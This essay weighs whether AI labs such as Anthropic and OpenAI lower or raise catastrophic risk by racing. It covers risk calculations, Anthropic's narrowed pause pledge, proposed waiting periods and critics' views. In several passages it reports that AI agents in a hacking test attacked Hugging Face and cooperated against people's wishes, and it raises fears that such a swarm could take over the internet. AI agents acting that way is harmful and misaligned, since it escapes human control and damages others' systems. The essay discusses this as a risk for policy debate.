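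In September, Amodei wrote that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers. But the benefits Anthropic can claim depend on whether others would build AI without it. If other companies will build it anyway, most of the cures AI makes possible will arrive without Anthropic, so it can claim credit only for its effect on how safe AI is, when it comes and who controls it. If nobody else would build it, Anthropic can claim all the benefits but is also responsible for all the risk.

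The safety argument compares total risk with and without the developer. Let r be the risk from a rival's system if the developer stays out. If it joins, it has a chance a of finishing first with a system of risk s. Otherwise a rival finishes first, with a risk r′ that may differ from r because the race has changed. The total risk is then

- r if the developer stays out
- a × s + (1 − a) × r′ if it joins.

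A developer who says "ours will be safer" is claiming that s is smaller than r′. Even if that is true, the second total can be larger than the first.

Suppose that without the new developer, a rival would launch a system with a 20% risk of catastrophe. Safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and the new developer's system would carry a quarter less risk than a rival's built at the same time. The new developer has an even chance of finishing first, but its arrival speeds up the race, so everyone has less time for safety work.

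| How much sooner the launch comes | Risk of a rival's system | Risk of the careful developer's system | Total risk if it joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sooner | 20% | 15% | 17.5% |
| 1 year | 22.2% | 16.7% | 19.4% |
| 2 years | 24.7% | 18.5% | 21.6% |
| 3 years | 27.4% | 20.6% | 24.0% |

Joining lowers the total risk if it speeds up the race by one year but raises it if the speed-up is two years. With a three-year speed-up, the total risk would be above 20% even if the careful developer were certain to win. Earlier cures could save at most about 2.4% of the people now alive, which is less than the four percentage points of extra risk.

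Amodei answers with what he calls the Race to the Top. Anthropic tries to make its rivals safer by publishing its methods and attracting staff who care about safety, which would lower r′. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies almost always become more interested. In one public example, Altman matched for OpenAI Amodei's September 2026 promise to give outside evaluators employee-level access, as Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* reports.

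This influence would have to be strong to make up for a much faster race. Anthropic's example would have to make rivals' systems about 13% less dangerous in the table's two-year case, and 29% less dangerous in the three-year case, before joining lowered the total. Amodei admits that Anthropic has more influence when it leads, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He believes the company's record supports its strategy, but he doesn't estimate either effect. He also helped start the race that Anthropic joined, by co-leading the OpenAI team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3.

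Other founders have reasoned the same way. OpenAI began in 2015 partly as a safer alternative to Google, Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and Musk presented xAI in 2023 as a safer competitor to both OpenAI and Google. Not all of these companies can be safer than their rivals, and each new one gave the others another reason to hurry.

The argument about authoritarian states is stronger, because a dictatorship with superintelligence could do lasting harm even if the technology worked perfectly. This is a good reason for democratic countries to stay ahead, but a weak reason for Anthropic in particular to keep building. Amodei himself says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so if Anthropic stopped, another American company would probably lead.

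The computer scientist David Krueger questions the claim that somebody will build the technology regardless. He told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that AI companies want someone to defuse the race but wrongly believe that nobody can. The most advanced systems need huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity. If governments denied everyone access to these, he said, the race couldn't continue at anything like its present pace. If he is right, r depends partly on what governments do, and a company might reduce the total risk more by campaigning for limits than by building a safer system.

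### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic once promised to delay any model that could pose a catastrophic risk until it had adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it narrowed that promise, and it now commits to holding back a dangerous model only while it believes it has a "significant lead", according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, which cites Axios. Live in the Future quotes Anthropic as saying that one company stopping would have a limited effect and would mainly change who leads.

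The formula gives this reasoning some support, even for a company that should never have joined the race. In the table's two-year case, joining raised the total risk from 20% to 21.6%. If the company now leaves and nobody can get the lost two years back, the danger increases again, because a rival will launch with a risk of 24.7%.

But the exception weakens the promise most when competitors are close, which is also when developers have the most reason to cut corners. If American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, Anthropic will seldom have a long enough lead to do much safety work.

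The exception also fails if everybody adopts it. Suppose two equally careful companies are a month apart, and a launch today would carry a 20% risk. If both wait a year, the risk falls to 18%. If only one waits, the other launches at 20% and takes the lead. Neither company has a significant lead now, so under the exception both launch at 20%, although both would be safer if they waited together.

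A promise to pause if rivals do the same would avoid this problem, provided each company could check that the others had paused. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", instead of companies deciding case by case when to slow down. OpenAI complains that it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

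Companies have nevertheless slowed down on their own for short periods. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, at what it called a "real competitive cost", and in November Anthropic delayed the training of a new model by at least six weeks. These pauses show that a company can stop for some weeks and still compete, but they are weak evidence about what would happen if it stopped for years.

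### An extra year or two

The dispute became public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". He thinks many people at OpenAI haven't absorbed how high the stakes are, while people at Anthropic understand them but believe that no one else will act responsibly and that they must therefore get there first. Outlook Business' *AI Firms Gambling With Our Lives* quotes him as calling this a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch "from a private company's Slack".

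Some of his former colleagues agreed with him about the danger. Evan Hubinger put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* the same week. He thought earlier calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He changed his mind because AI was starting to speed up the development of its own successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet. He wrote that slowing down could greatly reduce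 the risk if it allowed "an extra year or two" for safety work before AI reached critical levels of ability.

Whether that is true depends on how fast safety work goes. The table starts from a 10% risk.

| Share of the risk that safety work removes each year | Risk after 1 year | Risk after 2 years | Time to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 8.1% | 44 years |
| 50% | 5% | 2.5% | 7 years |
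| 90% | 1% | 0.1% | 2 years |

Amodei seems to expect something like the second or third row. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project is much less hopeful. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he thinks that getting the risk very low will take many years. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown, and to resume only if China refuses, and then as slowly as it safely can. Nobody has measured the rate of progress, but Hubinger's comment that Anthropic has no plan yet makes the most optimistic row hard to believe.

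Even in the first row, two extra years would lower the risk by 1.9 percentage points, while about 1.6% of people now alive would die during the wait. So if the risk is 10%, a two-year delay is just about worthwhile even for someone who counts only existing people and expects AI to save all of them. Anyone who also counts future generations has a far stronger reason to wait.

### Who refused to slow down

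According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Altman and Musk both backed Amodei's call to slow down, but Musk added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about accidents during training and testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

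The two most important governments were less receptive. According to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". China's Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

Amodei had given them some grounds for suspicion. He wants to restrict sales of advanced chips to China and insists that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. If China is sure to stay behind, it gains little from such a deal except a lower risk of a shared catastrophe such as human extinction. That may be enough, but only if its leaders think the danger is real. In September the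 two governments agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but it doesn't slow AI development.

On 30 November, Amodei proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which developers couldn't use a much more capable new model to improve its successors. He also wants the government to have the power to block dangerous training. He still thinks stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. A few hours later, Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay calling for limits on superintelligence. But they also called it "imperative" to continue building smarter AI because, according to OpenAI, it speeds up science, helps find treatments and strengthens national security.

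Lifland's group has estimated how much Amodei's measures would delay advances in AI. If the law required the 60–90 day wait for every improved model from January 2027, AI would take over all AI research about two months later than it otherwise would, and nearly all office work three and a half to five months later. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait, which would delay these milestones by about two weeks and four weeks respectively if it were kept up throughout. The six-week delay to one model's pretraining would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. These are median results from an uncertain model, and Lifland thinks the last one is slightly too low. But the measures would have to be far more effective than he estimates to provide even one of the years Amodei asked for.

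Amodei, by contrast, calls the six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. He and Lifland could both be right, because a delay can hurt one company but barely change when the technology arrives.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) says that by 1 December Amodei's proposals had met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". But the Democrats had just won sweeping victories in the midterm elections, and The Business Times thought this made safety laws more likely.

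### Critics who take the odds at face value

Some critics think the developers' own estimates are enough to condemn them. After Hubinger's post, the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote that employees of an American company were openly describing something like a weapon of mass destruction that they might set off by accident (Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*). He also complained that they had no interest in stopping, which was unfair to some of them, since Coxon had just resigned and Hubinger had said publicly that the company had no solution.

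Newport doubts that language models can become superintelligent. But he thinks a company that believes it is gambling with human extinction acts wrongly even if it has overestimated the danger. Someone who fires a gun into a crowd, believing it is loaded, does something terrible even if the gun turns out to be empty.

Developers would reply that this comparison ignores the other people with guns. A company that lowers the total risk by taking part can be doing good even if it believes there is a 10% chance of extinction. Coxon answers that accepting the race requires extraordinary confidence that no other option exists. That standard is reasonable, since developers are risking the lives of people who never agreed to it. Amodei's November essay doesn't meet it, because he asserts that a pause is infeasible without showing that the companies have seriously tried to arrange one. According to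 Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), Coxon is hopeful about coordination and thinks preventing a global race may require a temporary ban on improving models.

Newport suggests a narrower remedy. He wants companies to stop developing agents that run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and without the usual safety limits. He thinks companies would lose almost nothing, because most customers don't need such agents. Stopping would remove one source of accidents. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test of their hacking ability, and developers run such tests to find out how dangerous a model is. If developers stopped testing without also limiting what their models can do, they would know less about the danger. Containing the tests more tightly would avoid that problem.

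### Critics who reject the odds

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks fears of superintelligence rest on a confused idea of intelligence. He argues that people who predict disaster treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only by observing it and running experiments.

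The blogger Scott Alexander replied in an open letter that people don't need a perfect definition of intelligence to see that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, just as they can see that a cruise ship is bigger than a person even though "big" can mean tall, wide or heavy. He also cited a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, which found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI models' test scores. Models that are better at translation also tend to be better at programming and forecasting. In 2022 and 2023, Pinker had doubted that larger models would overcome the simple mistakes of their day, but later models did.

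Alexander has the stronger argument here. Progress may still level off, but Pinker's argument gives no reason to expect it to do so just below human ability. However, smarter AI isn't necessarily deadly. To conclude from greater intelligence that there is a 10% chance of extinction, one also needs reasons to think that developers will fail to control AI's goals and that the AI could defeat everyone who tried to stop it.

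Pinker's point about experiments is more useful, because it also applies to the benefits. If even a superintelligence needs months of laboratory work to learn how a virus behaves, it will be slower to make a weapon, but also slower to cure most major diseases. It would be inconsistent for a developer to use this limit to dismiss the danger but ignore it when promising cures within a decade. The limit also doesn't rule out a catastrophe, since an AI could do great harm with what people already know.

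David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, rejects the odds for a different reason. He accepts that loss of control is a legitimate worry, but said in May 2025 that people were hyping it to a level "that there's simply no evidence for". The attack on Hugging Face has since given some evidence that AI agents can cooperate against people's wishes. This makes it harder to treat loss of control as pure speculation, though it doesn't show how likely extinction is.

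### Is talk of extinction marketing?

Sacks also thinks Anthropic has a motive to exaggerate. In October 2025 he accused it of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it wants rules that would keep smaller competitors out (Freedom Bunker, *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World*, 2026). Others suspect that warnings about an all-powerful technology help to sell it. Alberto notes that some readers took Amodei's September essay for a marketing ploy ahead of Anthropic's November stock market listing. Jecker and her colleagues make a related complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from more familiar dangers.

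Krueger told the Canadian committee that it is "demonstrably false" to call these warnings a publicity stunt, because researchers were worried about extinction decades before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. He conceded that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products. But he thinks most of them are desperate, because they expect that within a few years they will build something that frightens them. He also thinks many want to get rich and some would welcome AI as humanity's successor.

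The worry predates the companies, so they didn't invent it, though they could still be using it to attract customers and investors. Coxon's case is better evidence of sincerity. He left two months before he would have received his shares, and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's value. He also says executives express more fear in private than in public, and one would expect the opposite from a publicity campaign. But this is one former employee's word, and people at these companies could sincerely believe in the danger and still be wrong.

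AI developers can sincerely believe their arguments and also benefit from them. Live in the Future points out that a pause for every company would preserve Anthropic's lead. In May 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year, and investors valued the company at $113 billion more than OpenAI. Quartz read *The Adolescence of Technology* as partly a "positioning statement" for Anthropic. But a rule that benefits Anthropic can also benefit everyone else, so people should judge each proposal by its likely effects.

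By that test, the charge of regulatory capture fits some of Amodei's proposals better than others. The proposed waiting period covers only frontier models much more capable than earlier ones, so it would mainly slow Anthropic and its largest rivals, not small companies. Mandatory testing before release could do more to protect the leaders if it became as slow as Sacks fears, because large companies can withstand delays more easily than start-ups. The limits on chip exports would clearly help American companies against Chinese ones, whether or not they improve safety.
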